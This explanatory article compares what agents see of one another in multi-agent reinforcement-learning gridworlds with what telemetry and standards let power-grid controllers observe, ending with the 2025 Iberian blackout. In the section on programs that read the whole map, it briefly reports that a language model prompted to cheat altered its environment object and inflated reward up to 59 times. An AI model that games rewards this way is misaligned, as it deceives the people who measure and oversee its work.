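# Telemetry, standardized interfaces and mutual observability among automated infrastructure controllers

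## What do agents in gridworld experiments see of one another?

Power grids, water systems and data networks run largely under automated controllers, which are software or devices that read measurements and set equipment without waiting for a person. Controllers with different owners often act on the same physical system, so the actions of one can help or hinder another. Each gets information about the others mostly through telemetry (measurements that equipment sends automatically to a distant receiver) and standardized interfaces (agreed formats and data points that let equipment from different makers exchange readings and commands). Mutual observability is the degree to which controllers can observe one another's state, actions, identity and plans, and know that others can observe theirs.

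This matters most in a social dilemma, where each party's best individual choice leaves all of them worse off. Cooperation there tends to rest on monitoring, meaning inference from available signals about whether another party kept to a cooperative pattern, and on retaliation, a costly response to a perceived defection. Both depend on who can see what. Much of the experimental evidence on cooperation among learning programs comes from gridworlds, simulated maps of cells on which agents move, collect rewards and affect one another. How far that evidence applies to infrastructure depends partly on how observation differs between the two settings. Observation in gridworlds is easier to describe precisely, because a designer had to write it in code.

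### The game in symbols

Most gridworld agents learn their strategies by reinforcement learning instead of having them programmed. An agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and an algorithm adjusts its policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) to increase total reward over time. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced social dilemmas that unfold over many moves. In its experiments, each learner treated the other as part of the environment and did not reason about what the other was learning.

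The formal object behind these experiments is the partially observable Markov game. For $N$ players it has these parts:

- A set of states $S$. A state $s$ is a complete description of the map at one step, with the position of every agent, apple and patch of waste.
- A set of actions $A_i$ for each player $i$, typically eight to ten: steps, turns, and one or two beams to fire.
- An observation function $O(s,i)$, which gives player $i$ its own partial view $o_i$ of the state.
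- A transition function $T(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, which takes the state and everybody's simultaneous actions and returns probabilities for the next state.
- A reward $r_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ for each player.

Player $i$ learns a policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$ to maximise $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_i\right]$, the expected discounted sum of its own rewards. The discount factor $\gamma$, often 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less.

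*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) defines an observation function whose only inputs are the current state and the player's number. The function has no noise term or delay. It does not report what the other players just chose, so an agent sees another's action only through whatever it changed on the map. The agents of 2017 also had no memory. Their policies read only the current view, so they could not respond to an offence committed a moment earlier unless it had left something visible. Later designs often add a recurrent layer, a network component that carries information from one step to the next.

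### Clean Up and Harvest

Two games recur through this literature, and *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) still treats both as standard benchmarks.

In Clean Up, agents collect apples in an orchard, at one point of reward each. Apples grow only if a river elsewhere on the map is clean enough, and waste keeps accumulating in the river. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, give the growth rule. If $F$ is the polluted fraction of the river, an apple regrows at a given step with probability

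$$0.03 \times \frac{0.32 - F}{0.32},$$

and not at all once $F$ passes 0.32. So a clean river gives a 3% chance per step, and a river with 16% pollution gives half that. Training episodes begin with the river saturated, which means that nobody eats until somebody cleans. Cleaning takes a trip to the river and a series of well-aimed shots with a cleaning beam, and an agent cannot harvest while it does this. The dilemma follows directly: as long as someone else cleans, staying in the orchard pays better, and if everyone stays in the orchard there are no apples.

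In Harvest, apples regrow faster when more unpicked apples are nearby, and an area that agents strip bare stays bare until the episode ends. In the 2018 version by Hughes and colleagues, an empty spot has a 5% chance of regrowing an apple at each step if three or more apples are within two cells, 2% with two, 0.5% with one, and zero with none. A spot with one remaining neighbour therefore takes about 200 steps to regrow on average, a fifth of a 1,000-step episode. An agent that leaves the last apples unpicked gives up the reward for them, and any other agent can still take them.

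Both games usually include a punishing beam. In the 2018 version, a hit takes one point from the agent that fires and fifty from the target, the value of fifty apples, and a miss has no penalty. The original Harvest, in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), has a "time-out" beam that removes its target from the game for 25 steps and does not directly affect anyone's reward. Agents in that experiment first learned to ignore the beam. After they had become good enough at harvesting to wreck the stock, they learned to fire at rivals near scarce apples. The stock recovered as a side effect, because fewer agents were left to eat it at any moment. These agents were competing for apples, and the beam works the same way for competition as for punishment, so a shot is not necessarily retaliation.

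### Inside and outside the window

In the usual setup, an agent sees a 15 × 15 square of cells centred on itself, rendered as a small colour image. *From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (2023) gives map sizes of 25 × 18 for Clean Up and 38 × 16 for Harvest, so the window covers at most half of the first map and 37% of the second. From a corner, it covers roughly 14% and 11%. If agents stood at random positions, each would see any particular other agent about a third of the time in Clean Up and a quarter of the time in Harvest. In practice, agents bunch around apples, and one at the far side of the orchard may see neither the river nor whoever is cleaning it. Human subjects in the 2025 experiment by Hughes and colleagues had a larger window, 27 × 27 cells on a 23 × 16 map. They could see the whole map from the middle, but part of it was out of sight in 94.3% of steps.

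Agents normally can't see one another's rewards either. The 2018 paper is an exception. Its agents dislike unequal outcomes, and to make this work Hughes and colleagues let each of them observe a running, smoothed total of every player's reward. One agent averse to falling behind was enough to police a group of five in Harvest, but it had information about everyone's rewards that the 15 × 15 images don't contain. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) observe that most algorithms that reliably reach good outcomes in such games without a separate training phase need public rewards or a way to redistribute them. They doubt that this requirement is realistic, since a reward function may be proprietary or built from private user data, and humans in the same system cannot publish theirs.

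Agents in gridworld experiments usually cannot send one another messages. Perolat and colleagues point out that their agents cannot bargain, build consensus or appeal to an official. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) present a suite of more than 80 test scenarios in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, and name communication as the largest area of existing research that they left out. Their agents also have to discover the rules of the game by acting. Designers may show an agent its co-players' observations and rewards during training, but not during testing. Some newer worlds do allow messages. In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents on a grid can broadcast text, and each receives broadcasts only from beings within its field of view.

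The agents' view is narrow, but within it their observations are far better than most instruments could supply. If a cell shows an apple, an apple is there at that moment. Sensors don't drift, readings don't arrive late, and agents can't fake their positions or claim cleaning they didn't do. Some designs also show what an agent did recently. In the two games that Vinitsky and colleagues use, an agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted or the pollution it last cleaned, and fades to grey after eating, so its colour reveals free-riding. Degraded readings are rare, but one condition of the 2025 Clean Up study adds heavy noise to the agents' record of one another's contributions to imitate the limits of human attention.

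Agents in gridworlds often miss a defection because they were looking at another part of the map, but they hardly ever see one that did not happen. They therefore rarely retaliate against an innocent party because of a false reading, a central worry wherever signals are noisy.

### Five kinds of knowledge

"Seeing" another controller can mean at least five things, and an observer may have any of them without the rest.

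1. **The shared state.** This is the condition of the common resource: apples, pollution, or in a power grid voltage and frequency. Gridworld agents know it exactly within the window and have to infer it beyond. An agent in the orchard gets an indirect reading of the river from how fast apples come back.
2. **The other's action.** An agent in view shows its movements and its beam. Out of view, an action survives only as a trace. A bare patch in Harvest reveals that somebody took the last apple, and that is all.
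3. **Who acted.** In the original Harvest every agent appears blue in its own view and red in everyone else's. With a dozen agents on the map, nothing in the image separates the one that stripped a patch from the one that spared it. Later versions often give each agent its own colour, and the 2025 experiment found that human groups cleaned much less when all the others looked alike.
4. **What the other intends.** No reading of this exists in the standard games. An observer can sometimes guess from movement, since an agent on its way to the river will probably clean, but policies and rewards stay private.
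5. **Whether the other knows that it is under observation.** With centred windows of equal size, sight is symmetric: if B is in A's window, A is in B's. An agent could in principle learn to use this. The 2017 games had forward-facing windows, 15 or 20 cells ahead and 10 to each side with nothing behind, so there one agent could follow another unseen.

The fifth item, whether an agent knows it can be seen, gets little attention in the gridworld papers, probably because symmetric windows provide that knowledge automatically. Deterrence depends on it, because a party that does not know it is visible has no reason to behave differently.

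### Programs that read the whole map

Some recent experiments do not limit agents to a window. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), a language model writes each policy as a Python program, ten agents run that program in Clean Up or Gathering (an apple-collecting game with a tagging beam), and the model revises the program using the results. Gallego calls the game a partially observable Markov game, but the formal definition lists no observation function. The policies are functions $\pi: S \times \{1, \dots, N\} \to A$ that read the full state, which Gallego describes as "a deliberate design choice".

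Measured against the five items, this setup is close to the opposite extreme. Every program has access to the entire map, including each agent's position. It also has something close to information about the other agents' intentions, because all ten agents run the same deterministic code and any of them could compute another's next move by running the function with that agent's number. The better programs divided the map into territories without firing at anyone, and scaled the number of cleaners to the level of pollution. Scaling the cleaners this way requires the total pollution level, which a 15 × 15 window would not show.

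The best of these programs earned the group 2.75 points per step in Clean Up, against −0.16 for a conventional learner with hand-made features. It is unclear how much of this gain came from what the programs could see, because they also drew on a language model's prior knowledge and were guaranteed that every agent ran the same code, and Gallego did not test a version with a restricted view. When Gallego prompted a model to cheat, it wrote programs that altered the environment object they were given and inflated reward by up to 59 times, while the measured social outcomes also improved. Readings in a gridworld are therefore safe from forgery only while agents cannot alter the simulator.

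### Sight and reach

An agent with a window can generally punish only the agents it can see, and it can soon punish most of those. In the original Harvest, the view and the beam are both specified to extend 20 cells ahead, although the run behind the main training curves used a beam of 10. Later experiments use shorter beams. Vinitsky and colleagues give their agents nine cells of forward view and a beam of three. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) also uses a beam of three, in a variant of Harvest with separate apple patches. Agents in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) play that variant with the usual window, so they see seven cells ahead.

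Those gaps are large in cells but small in time, because an agent moves one cell per step. It needs four to six steps to bring a stationary offender from the edge of its view into range, and episodes last a thousand steps. For practical purposes, an agent that notices a defection can respond to it, and an offender that moves out of range is also close to leaving view. The target's view matches the beam's range less closely. A three-cell beam can hit one of Vinitsky's agents from behind, beyond the single cell it sees in that direction, and the victim then cannot identify the attacker.

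The game's definition doesn't require this arrangement. The observation function and the effects of a beam are separate pieces of code, and a designer could let an agent watch the whole map and fine nobody, or fine someone it has never seen. Vinitsky and colleagues make the same point with the example of a restaurant customer who leaves a one-star review days after the meal, and their own agents receive a public record of every sanction, wherever on the map it happened. But their beams are still short-range. When distance varies in a standard gridworld, the ability to monitor and the ability to retaliate change together, so an experiment that finds more cooperation at close range cannot show which of the two produced it.

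## What do real infrastructure controllers see of one another?

In a power grid, instruments, polling schedules, contracts and regulations together determine what each controller sees, and different organisations are responsible for each. In a gridworld, a single observation function determines what every agent sees. Electricity has the most detailed public rules, but water systems, pipelines and railways use much the same architecture, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a manual on industrial control systems from NIST, the US standards agency.

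### From a sensor to the control room

Measuring the power flowing through a high-voltage line starts with transformers at the substation, which scale the line's voltage and current down to levels that electronics can handle. A meter or a protective relay (a device that detects faults and opens circuit breakers) then samples both many times in each cycle and computes the flow. At this stage, almost nothing can read the result except the device itself and whatever its owner has connected to the same local network.

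In newer substations that network often follows IEC 61850, an international standard that gives each function a fixed name, such as XCBR for a circuit breaker and MMXU for a set of measurements. The fastest traffic is the raw waveform, typically 4,000 samples a second on a 50 Hz grid and 4,800 on a 60 Hz one. Slower reports go to the substation's own computer. Short messages called GOOSE messages signal events such as a breaker trip, and the most urgent have to arrive within about three milliseconds. A device sends them to the whole local network, and any device configured to receive them can do so without going through a control room. This is probably the clearest case in the grid of controllers observing one another directly. But the devices usually have the same owner, so they don't face a social dilemma.

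A remote terminal unit (RTU), a rugged computer at the site, gathers readings from the relays and meters. A control server at a distant control centre polls the RTU, which means it requests the latest values on a schedule. NIST also describes systems in which the server polls the relays directly. The servers, communication links, field units and operators' screens together make up the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system.

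Control centres usually communicate with field devices over DNP3 in North America and IEC 60870-5-104 in Europe and much of Asia. Both protocols carry readings up to the centre, as on/off states, measured values and running totals, and carry commands and setpoints (target values) down. Each reading has an address and a set of quality flags, which can show that the device has lost contact with its sensor or that someone has typed in a substitute value. In DNP3, the centre can poll for all current values or only for changes since the last poll, and a field device can also report a change unprompted. Engineers normally set a deadband, a minimum change below which the device reports nothing. With a deadband of 0.5 MW, a flow that drifts from 100 to 100.4 MW triggers no report, although a poll of all values would still return the new figure.

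The operating company's staff and software at the control centre receive readings from all of its sites. Equipment at any one site ordinarily receives readings only from that site. NIST notes that most relays and similar devices can act on their own programming without instructions from the centre. The fastest controllers in the system therefore have the least data to work from, while the control centre, which has the most, is among the slowest.

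### Several clocks

Update intervals in the grid differ by a factor of more than a million. These are typical values:

| Signal | How often | Who reads it first |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform samples in a substation | Every 0.2 to 0.25 milliseconds | Relays on the local network |
| GOOSE event message | On an event, within about 3 milliseconds for the most urgent | Relays on the local network |
| Synchronized phasor measurement | 30 or 60 times a second (25 or 50 on 50 Hz grids) | Transmission operator |
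| SCADA poll | Every 2 to 10 seconds | The company operating the equipment |
| Transfer between control centres | Every few seconds to a minute | The centre named in the agreement |
| State estimate | Every 1 to 5 minutes | The operator that computes it |
| Customer meter | One value per 15 to 60 minutes, often delivered hours later | The local utility or its data company |

A synchronized phasor measurement records the size and phase angle of a voltage or current, with a satellite time stamp accurate to about a microsecond. Two readings with the same time stamp describe the same instant, even if they come from opposite ends of a country. A screen showing a thousand ordinary SCADA readings usually mixes values taken several seconds apart.

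In a gridworld, each agent sees the map once per step and moves once per step. On a power grid, devices can act much faster than the operator observes them. Solar plants, wind farms and batteries connect through inverters, electronic devices that convert their output to the grid's alternating current. Most installed inverters can track grid conditions in milliseconds and react almost instantly, according to the *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026), a decision by FERC, the US federal energy regulator. Suppose a battery stops providing a service it has promised, then resumes two seconds later. If the operator polls every four seconds, half of such lapses will fall between polls. A fast event recorder or an unprompted report could catch them, if someone had set one up. An agent in Clean Up cannot lapse between observations, because it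 cannot leave the river and come back within a single step.

### State estimation

Readings contain small errors and contradict one another, and some parts of the network have no meter. Transmission control centres therefore run a state estimator, a program that searches for the set of network conditions that best fits all the readings.

Suppose one line brings power into a substation and two lines take it out. The meters read 100 MW coming in, and 61 and 42 MW going out. These can't all be right, because power in must equal power out, ignoring small losses. If all three meters are equally reliable, the best fit is 101 MW in, with 60 and 41 MW out. If the last meter fails, the estimator can still subtract 61 from 100 and assign 39 MW to that line. But it can no longer check the other two readings, so any error in them carries into the result.

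For a whole network, the program solves the same kind of problem with thousands of readings:

$$\min_x \sum_i \frac{\left(z_i - h_i(x)\right)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Here $z_i$ is the reading from meter $i$, and $x$ is the unknown state, the size and phase angle of the voltage at every node of the network. The function $h_i(x)$ gives the reading that meter $i$ should show in state $x$ according to the laws of electricity, and $\sigma_i$ is that meter's typical error. Dividing by $\sigma_i^2$ gives more weight to the more accurate meters. A reading far from its fitted value is suspect, and the program can discard it and solve again if enough other meters cover the same area. The calculation also requires data on which breakers are closed, and an error in that data can distort the estimate around the affected breaker.

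A gridworld agent with memory faces a similar task for the cells outside its window, but it must learn to do it by trial and error, whereas the state estimator starts with known physics and a map. The estimator gives the operator a far wider but less exact view than any gridworld agent has. It estimates the physical state, which reveals little about conduct. If three plants connect at one node and a meter measures only their total, the estimator reports only that total.

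ERCOT (2025), which operates most of the Texas grid, specifies a tag in its data-exchange handbook that lets later recipients tell whether a number came from an instrument or a calculation. The tag marks a value as telemetered, entered by hand, calculated from other values, or estimated by the state estimator.

### Across the boundary to a neighbouring operator

Electricity flows across company boundaries, so an operator also needs some readings from its neighbours. The standard for sharing these readings between utilities is the Inter-Control Center Communications Protocol (ICCP, or TASE.2), according to *UUDEX*, the Department of Energy's description of a project to replace it.

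One control centre reads values from another, and the second can also read from the first. NettedAutomation (1999), a consultancy on protocols for such exchanges, explains that a centre can read only what the data's owner has unlocked for it in a bilateral table. An operator with five neighbours can keep five of these tables and show each neighbour a different part of its network. In gridworld terms, the bilateral table is an observation function that two parties negotiate one data point at a time.

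*Secure ICCP* (Rice, Dayley and colleagues, 2017) describes how this negotiation works in the western United States. Engineers at each company fill out a standard form listing the data points they want and the direction and frequency of each transfer. Each side then checks that the other needs what it has asked for. Renewals are usually quick, but other approvals can take a long time. Physical access can also be slow. The researchers' laboratory began trying to connect to the regional operators' network in March 2014 and succeeded in August.

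ICCP carries more than periodic measurements. iTeh Standards, a distributor of standards documents, lists monitoring of data sets, control of devices, time series and "information messages" among the protocol's capabilities. Control centres can therefore use it to signal one another explicitly, although they usually use it for measurements and equipment status.

Each transfer adds to a reading's age. If an operator polls a substation every four seconds and passes the value on every ten, the neighbour may see a value that is 14 seconds old, plus transmission time. Such readings are adequate for tracking a line as it warms over several minutes, but not for seeing what an inverter did during a fault.

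The basic protocol also sends its contents as plain text and does not verify who sent them. Products have included a secure version since 2003, but Rice and colleagues found that utilities rarely used it, if at all. Most ran the ordinary version through encrypted tunnels or private networks instead. The researchers got a secure link working in their laboratory, but gave up on one with Peak Reliability, which oversaw the western grid at the time, after software trouble and staff shortages. The software can fall back to an unprotected connection when the secure one fails. On the system they tested, the visible warning was two words on a screen turning from black to red. So someone who got inside the private network could probably alter readings without much more difficulty.

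### Two batteries on one line

Operators can therefore observe much about one another by agreement. Individual plants are in a very different position. For example, two batteries with different owners, A and B, may be on the same local distribution line. Each can raise or lower the voltage at the other's terminals, and both may be competing to sell the same service.

In much of the United States, the technical standard for such equipment is IEEE 1547-2018, which covers small generators and batteries on distribution networks. It requires each of them to have a communication port that can supply:

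- **Nameplate and configuration data**, such as maker, model and maximum power.
- **Live readings**: real power, reactive power (the part of the flow that supports voltage and does no net work), voltage, frequency, connection status, operating state and alarms. A battery also reports its state of charge.
- **Settings**, which an authorised party can read and change. They include a cap on output, the voltage and frequency limits at which the unit disconnects, and the curve that ties its reactive power to the local voltage.

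The port must support at least one of three protocols (DNP3, IEEE 2030.5 or SunSpec Modbus) and respond to a read request within 30 seconds. The standard requires the port to exist, but the local utility decides whether anything connects to it. The connected system normally belongs to the utility or to an aggregator, a company that manages many small units together. The standard does not require A's port to give B any data.

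If 100 plants are each linked only to one operator, there are 100 links, and 4,950 pairs of plants have no direct link. The data lists in ERCOT's handbook follow the same pattern. Scheduling entities, the companies that represent generators and batteries in the Texas market, send ERCOT readings for each resource, including the state of charge of batteries. ERCOT sends back data for each entity and resource, and publishes a separate set of values to all market participants. In April 2025 it added the storage fleet's total charging power to this public set, so a battery owner can see the total but cannot tell from it which batteries are charging.

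What A does have is a measurement of its own voltage, and B's behaviour leaves a trace there. For a line with resistance $R$ and reactance $X$ shared by both batteries, a change in B's real power $\Delta P$ and reactive power $\Delta Q$ shifts the voltage at A by roughly

$$\Delta V \approx \frac{R\,\Delta P + X\,\Delta Q}{V}.$$

On a 12.47 kV line, a common voltage in the United States, with one ohm of shared resistance, an extra 1 MW from B raises A's voltage by about 80 volts, or 0.64%. IEEE 1547 allows a 1% error in steady voltage readings, but much of that error is likely to be a constant offset, so A may well detect the change. A can't determine whether B caused it, just as an agent in Harvest can't determine from a bare patch who caused it. A factory switching off 1 MW of machinery would have nearly the same effect on A's voltage, and the utility's own voltage equipment might too.

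Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, which makes it the closest thing the grid has to a public signal that all parties receive identically. But it is of little use for watching an individual plant. If losing 2,000 MW lowers the frequency of a large grid by 0.1 Hz, a 50 MW plant that withholds all its output lowers it by 0.0025 Hz, a quarter of the 0.01 Hz accuracy that IEEE 1547 requires of steady frequency readings.

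There are exceptions, such as a solar plant and a battery on one site, which often share a plant controller that reads both, and small self-contained grids, which may exchange data among all their units. These arrangements tend to have a single owner or manager, so plants have the most data about each other where their interests conflict least. In most gridworlds, an agent that can affect another can also observe it, but this does not hold for separately owned plants. Battery A can affect battery B all day without receiving data about it, while the operator can observe both and may be able to limit both.

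### Who must send data, and who may not see it

Technical standards make data exchange possible, and reliability rules require much of it. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the rules for North America, and in the United States they bind companies once FERC approves them. Two of these rules, TOP-003 and IRO-010, cover operating data. TOP-003 covers the data needed by transmission operators, who run the high-voltage lines, and balancing authorities, who keep supply equal to demand in an area. IRO-010 covers the data needed by reliability coordinators, who oversee several operators at once.

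The two rules have a similar structure. Under NERC's *Transmission Operator and Balancing Authority Data and Information Specification and Collection*, the current text of TOP-003, an operator specifies the data it needs for next-day studies, real-time monitoring and real-time assessments. The specification gives deadlines or update intervals, accuracy criteria, and a format and secure transfer method that both sides can agree on. The operator sends the specification to whoever has the data, and the recipients must comply and keep 90 days of evidence that they did. Besides ordinary telemetry, the specification must cover notices of faulty protection equipment and, for cold weather, generators' operating limits, including those due to fuel supply and stocks.

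Under this rule, generator owners only supply data. Transmission operators and balancing authorities can issue specifications, including to one another, but a generator cannot send one to a rival. The duty to share therefore reinforces the upward flow of data. It also gives every supplier a written list of what the operator will see, which is far more explicit than what a gridworld agent could infer from the size of its observation window.

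TOP-003-7 became enforceable on 1 October 2026, on the schedule in Coyne's *Standards Update* (2026), and IRO-010-5 took effect on 1 July 2025, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2025). Their approved successors, TOP-003-8 and IRO-010-6, replace them on 1 April 2029. FERC's 2026 order describes the changes as minor. The new versions explicitly mention data specific to inverter-based plants, and require the models that plants submit for operations to be consistent with those they submit for planning. The drafting team wrote in NERC's *Consideration of FERC Order 901 Directives* (2025) that the existing rules already let operators request any data, and that naming inverters just made this clear. Texas RE, the regional enforcement body, reported that a further version, TOP-003-9, passed a ballot in August 2026 and still needed a final one.

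Not every small plant has to supply data on request. Owners of inverter-based plants outside the main high-voltage system have to register with NERC only if the plants total at least 20 MVA (roughly 20 MW) and connect at 60 kV or more. FERC's order exempts smaller plants from the mandatory standards if they have no material effect on the grid. Where small plants matter collectively, distribution companies provide aggregate models of them. The transmission operator may therefore see a rooftop solar system only as part of an aggregate model, a limit that investigators of the 2025 Iberian blackout also encountered.

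Other rules keep data away from people who could profit from it. A company that runs transmission lines and also trades electricity could let its traders see the control room's screens, so that they would know about a failing line before their competitors did. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards of Conduct* (2022) forbid this in the United States. Transmission staff must work independently of marketing staff, who sell power in wholesale markets. Marketing staff may have no more access to the control centre than other customers have, and nobody may pass them non-public transmission information. If ordinary transmission information leaks to them, the company must immediately publish it on its website. If the leak involves customers' confidential data or sensitive information about critical infrastructure, the company publishes only a notice that the leak took place.

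These rules are still current. FERC's *The Standards of Conduct for Transmission Providers Include Three Primary Rules*, updated in January 2026, lists the same core duties. The wording of the *Independent functioning rule* in the Code of Federal Regulations was unchanged as of February 2026.

FERC's Standards of Conduct restrict communication between transmission and marketing staff, but allow them to exchange information that they need to keep the system running or restore it, or that may affect which generators run, if the company keeps a record for five years. FERC also amended its regulations in 2013 to let gas pipelines and electric transmission companies share non-public operating information with each other, since many power plants depend on gas. The Standards of Conduct don't cover independent system operators, such as those that run many regional US markets, or exchanges between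 unrelated generators.

They were also written when traders were people. The definition of marketing staff covers an "employee, contractor, consultant or agent" who personally trades from day to day, and does not mention software. If one program both read control-room data and wrote market bids, the company would presumably still break the rule against conduits, but the rules don't directly address this case.

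### What a shared format leaves out

Even when data arrives in an agreed format, the two sides have to agree on what it means. ERCOT's handbook has separate conventions for units, status codes and the sign of a measured flow, since a reading of "+50 MW" is ambiguous unless both sides know which direction is positive. Transmission companies in Texas also have many older data names that don't follow the handbook's conventions, which ERCOT lets them keep.

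The larger omission is the reason for a controller's behavior. A battery may report an output of 5 MW and a setpoint of 5 MW while its owner is selling at a high price, following an instruction from the operator, trimming a factory's peak demand or running a test. The interface would show the same data in each case, but the reason affects what the battery will do next and whether a sudden stop would count as a defection, a completed job or a fault.

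Operators do get some information about intentions, including schedules for the next day and limits such as fuel stocks. Through an IEEE 1547 port, a utility can also read part of a unit's policy, the curve that ties reactive power to voltage. The utility can then predict how the unit will respond to a voltage it has not yet experienced, which few gridworld agents could do for one another. But the curve doesn't describe the rest of the controller's behaviour, and the standard has no data point for an objective, a price forecast or the weights of a learned policy. A controller that learned to earn money at its neighbours' expense could still report every required value correctly.

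The real side of the comparison needs two columns, because a plant's controller and an operator's control centre see such different things.

| | Gridworld agent, usual design | Plant or battery controller | Operator's control centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared state** | Exact inside the window, nothing beyond it | Voltage and frequency at its own terminals | Wide view from telemetry and state estimation |
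| **Other's action** | Visible inside the window, traces beyond it | Only traces in voltage and frequency, plus any published totals | Output and status of metered plants; small ones often in aggregate |
| **Who acted** | Clear if agents have their own colours | Usually unknown | Known where equipment has its own meter |
| **What the other intends** | Not shown | Not shown | Schedules, limits and some control settings, but no objectives |
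| **Whether the other knows it is under observation** | Implied by equal, centred windows | Rivals rarely observe each other | Suppliers know from written specifications and agreements |
| **Delay** | None | Milliseconds for its own readings; usually no feed from rivals | Seconds for SCADA, minutes for state estimates, often hours for customer meters |
| **Noise** | Usually none | Small meter errors; many possible causes for one change | Meter errors, missing points and readings from different moments |
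| **Forgeability** | None unless agents can alter the simulator | Rivals can't easily fake its own sensors, but can shift the voltage they measure | Suppliers control many of the instruments, and ICCP links often rely on the surrounding network for security |

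## How much do grid operators fail to see?

In theory, operators in a control centre can see far more of their power grid than a gridworld agent can see of its map. Investigations of large failures are a good way to check this, because investigators reconstruct what the equipment did and can compare it with the data operators had at the time.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. The trade publication Digital Substation puts the lost load at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. More than 50 million people lost power, and Spain's transmission system was fully restored at about 04:00 the next day. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes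 the event as the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage and attributes it to a combination of causes.

Voltage control means keeping the voltage throughout a network within limits, mostly by adjusting reactive power. Equipment raises the local voltage when it supplies reactive power and lowers it when it absorbs reactive power. A long high-voltage line also supplies some when it carries little power.

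POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed summary of the panel's findings, and ENTSO-E's own briefing give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power oscillates across the grid in two episodes. Spanish and French operators damp the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raises voltage |
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, small wind and solar units lose another 208 MW, and net demand on distribution networks rises by about 317 MW |
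| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on overvoltage and cuts off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation near Badajoz disconnects |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 928 MW of wind and solar disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

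Most of the plants involved did what their owners had set them to do. Spanish renewable plants generally ran at a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power in constant proportion to real power. A plant that produces $P$ and absorbs $Q$ then follows

$$Q = P \tan\varphi,$$

where the angle $\varphi$ is a fixed setting. At a power factor of 0.98, for example, $\tan\varphi$ is about 0.2, so plants that cut their output by 500 MW also stop absorbing about 100 megavars of reactive power. Voltage doesn't appear in the formula. A plant in voltage-control mode follows something closer to $Q = k(V - V_{\text{ref}})$ and absorbs more as the voltage $V$ rises above its target.

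Protection devices made the problem worse. When the voltage at a plant gets too high, its protection disconnects it to prevent damage, but the plant then stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises for its neighbours. Suppose three plants disconnect at 435, 437 and 440 kV, and each holds the voltage down by 3 kV while connected. If the voltage reaches 436 kV, the first plant trips and the voltage rises to 439 kV. That trips the second plant, the voltage rises to 442 kV, and the third plant trips too. If the first plant's limit had been 440 kV, all three would have stayed connected.

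Rooftop solar also contributed, though less obviously. As panels switched off, the homes and businesses below them drew more power from the grid. Power that had been travelling long distances now went to these local customers, which left some transmission lines more lightly loaded and raised their voltage. The cascade could happen without any owner doing anything wrong or even knowing about the other plants.

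### Missing data and missing time

Operators could not see the small solar units because distribution companies had no actual production data from generators below 1 MW, pv magazine reports. The panel had to rely on aggregate data that two inverter manufacturers volunteered. These units were a modest part of the total. Net demand rose by 317 MW, which the panel attributes only partly to rooftop systems, while more than 2.5 GW of generation was lost. But the small units switched off early, while the voltage was still climbing.

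The second gap concerned large conventional plants, which operators could otherwise observe well. Spanish rules required these plants to absorb or supply reactive power according to a reference value, and several did not do so reliably. Operators had no real-time display of the difference between what the system required and what the plants delivered. According to Miguel de Simón Martín, an engineer at the University of León, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators confirms event was caused by multiple factors*, a generator complied if it met its reference in at least 75% of hourly samples, so it could miss 180 out of 720 and still pass. There was no financial penalty for failing. The rule also did not specify how fast a plant had to respond, so even one with a perfect compliance record could have contributed nothing during the critical 90 seconds.

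Many plants also had protection settings that did not match the rules. Some disconnected below the voltage they were supposed to withstand, or without the required delay, and at least ten of the trips violated the applicable requirements. Voltage telemetry could not have revealed this in advance, because a plant that trips at 430 kV and one that trips at 440 kV produce identical readings until the voltage reaches 430 kV. Detecting the difference before then requires inspecting the settings or testing the plant.

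Even after the blackout, investigators had trouble establishing some of what happened. Several plant owners had no fault records for disconnections before the blackout, and the cause of the 208 MW loss from small wind and solar units remains unknown. Digital Substation adds that there were too few synchronized phasor measurements to fully reconstruct the oscillations.

The grid operator could see the high-voltage network itself. Significant voltage swings had begun by 10:30, and the operator had been countering them with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. It had disconnected some of these during the oscillations, when voltage was low. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. The rest could have helped, but staff had to decide to connect it and then switch it in manually, and only 79 seconds passed between the start of the final voltage rise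 and the loss of synchronism.

Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish transmission operator, argues that such static devices cannot make up for the dynamic control that certain generators were obliged to provide. According to pv Europe, solar industry associations replied that the law did not allow renewable plants to take part in voltage control at the time. Spain changed the relevant procedure in June 2025. Both sides have an interest in the answer, but their points are compatible. Spain's rules included both the fixed power factor and a thin safety margin. They let the 400 kV network reach 435 kV at times, while some generators only had to stay connected up to that voltage.

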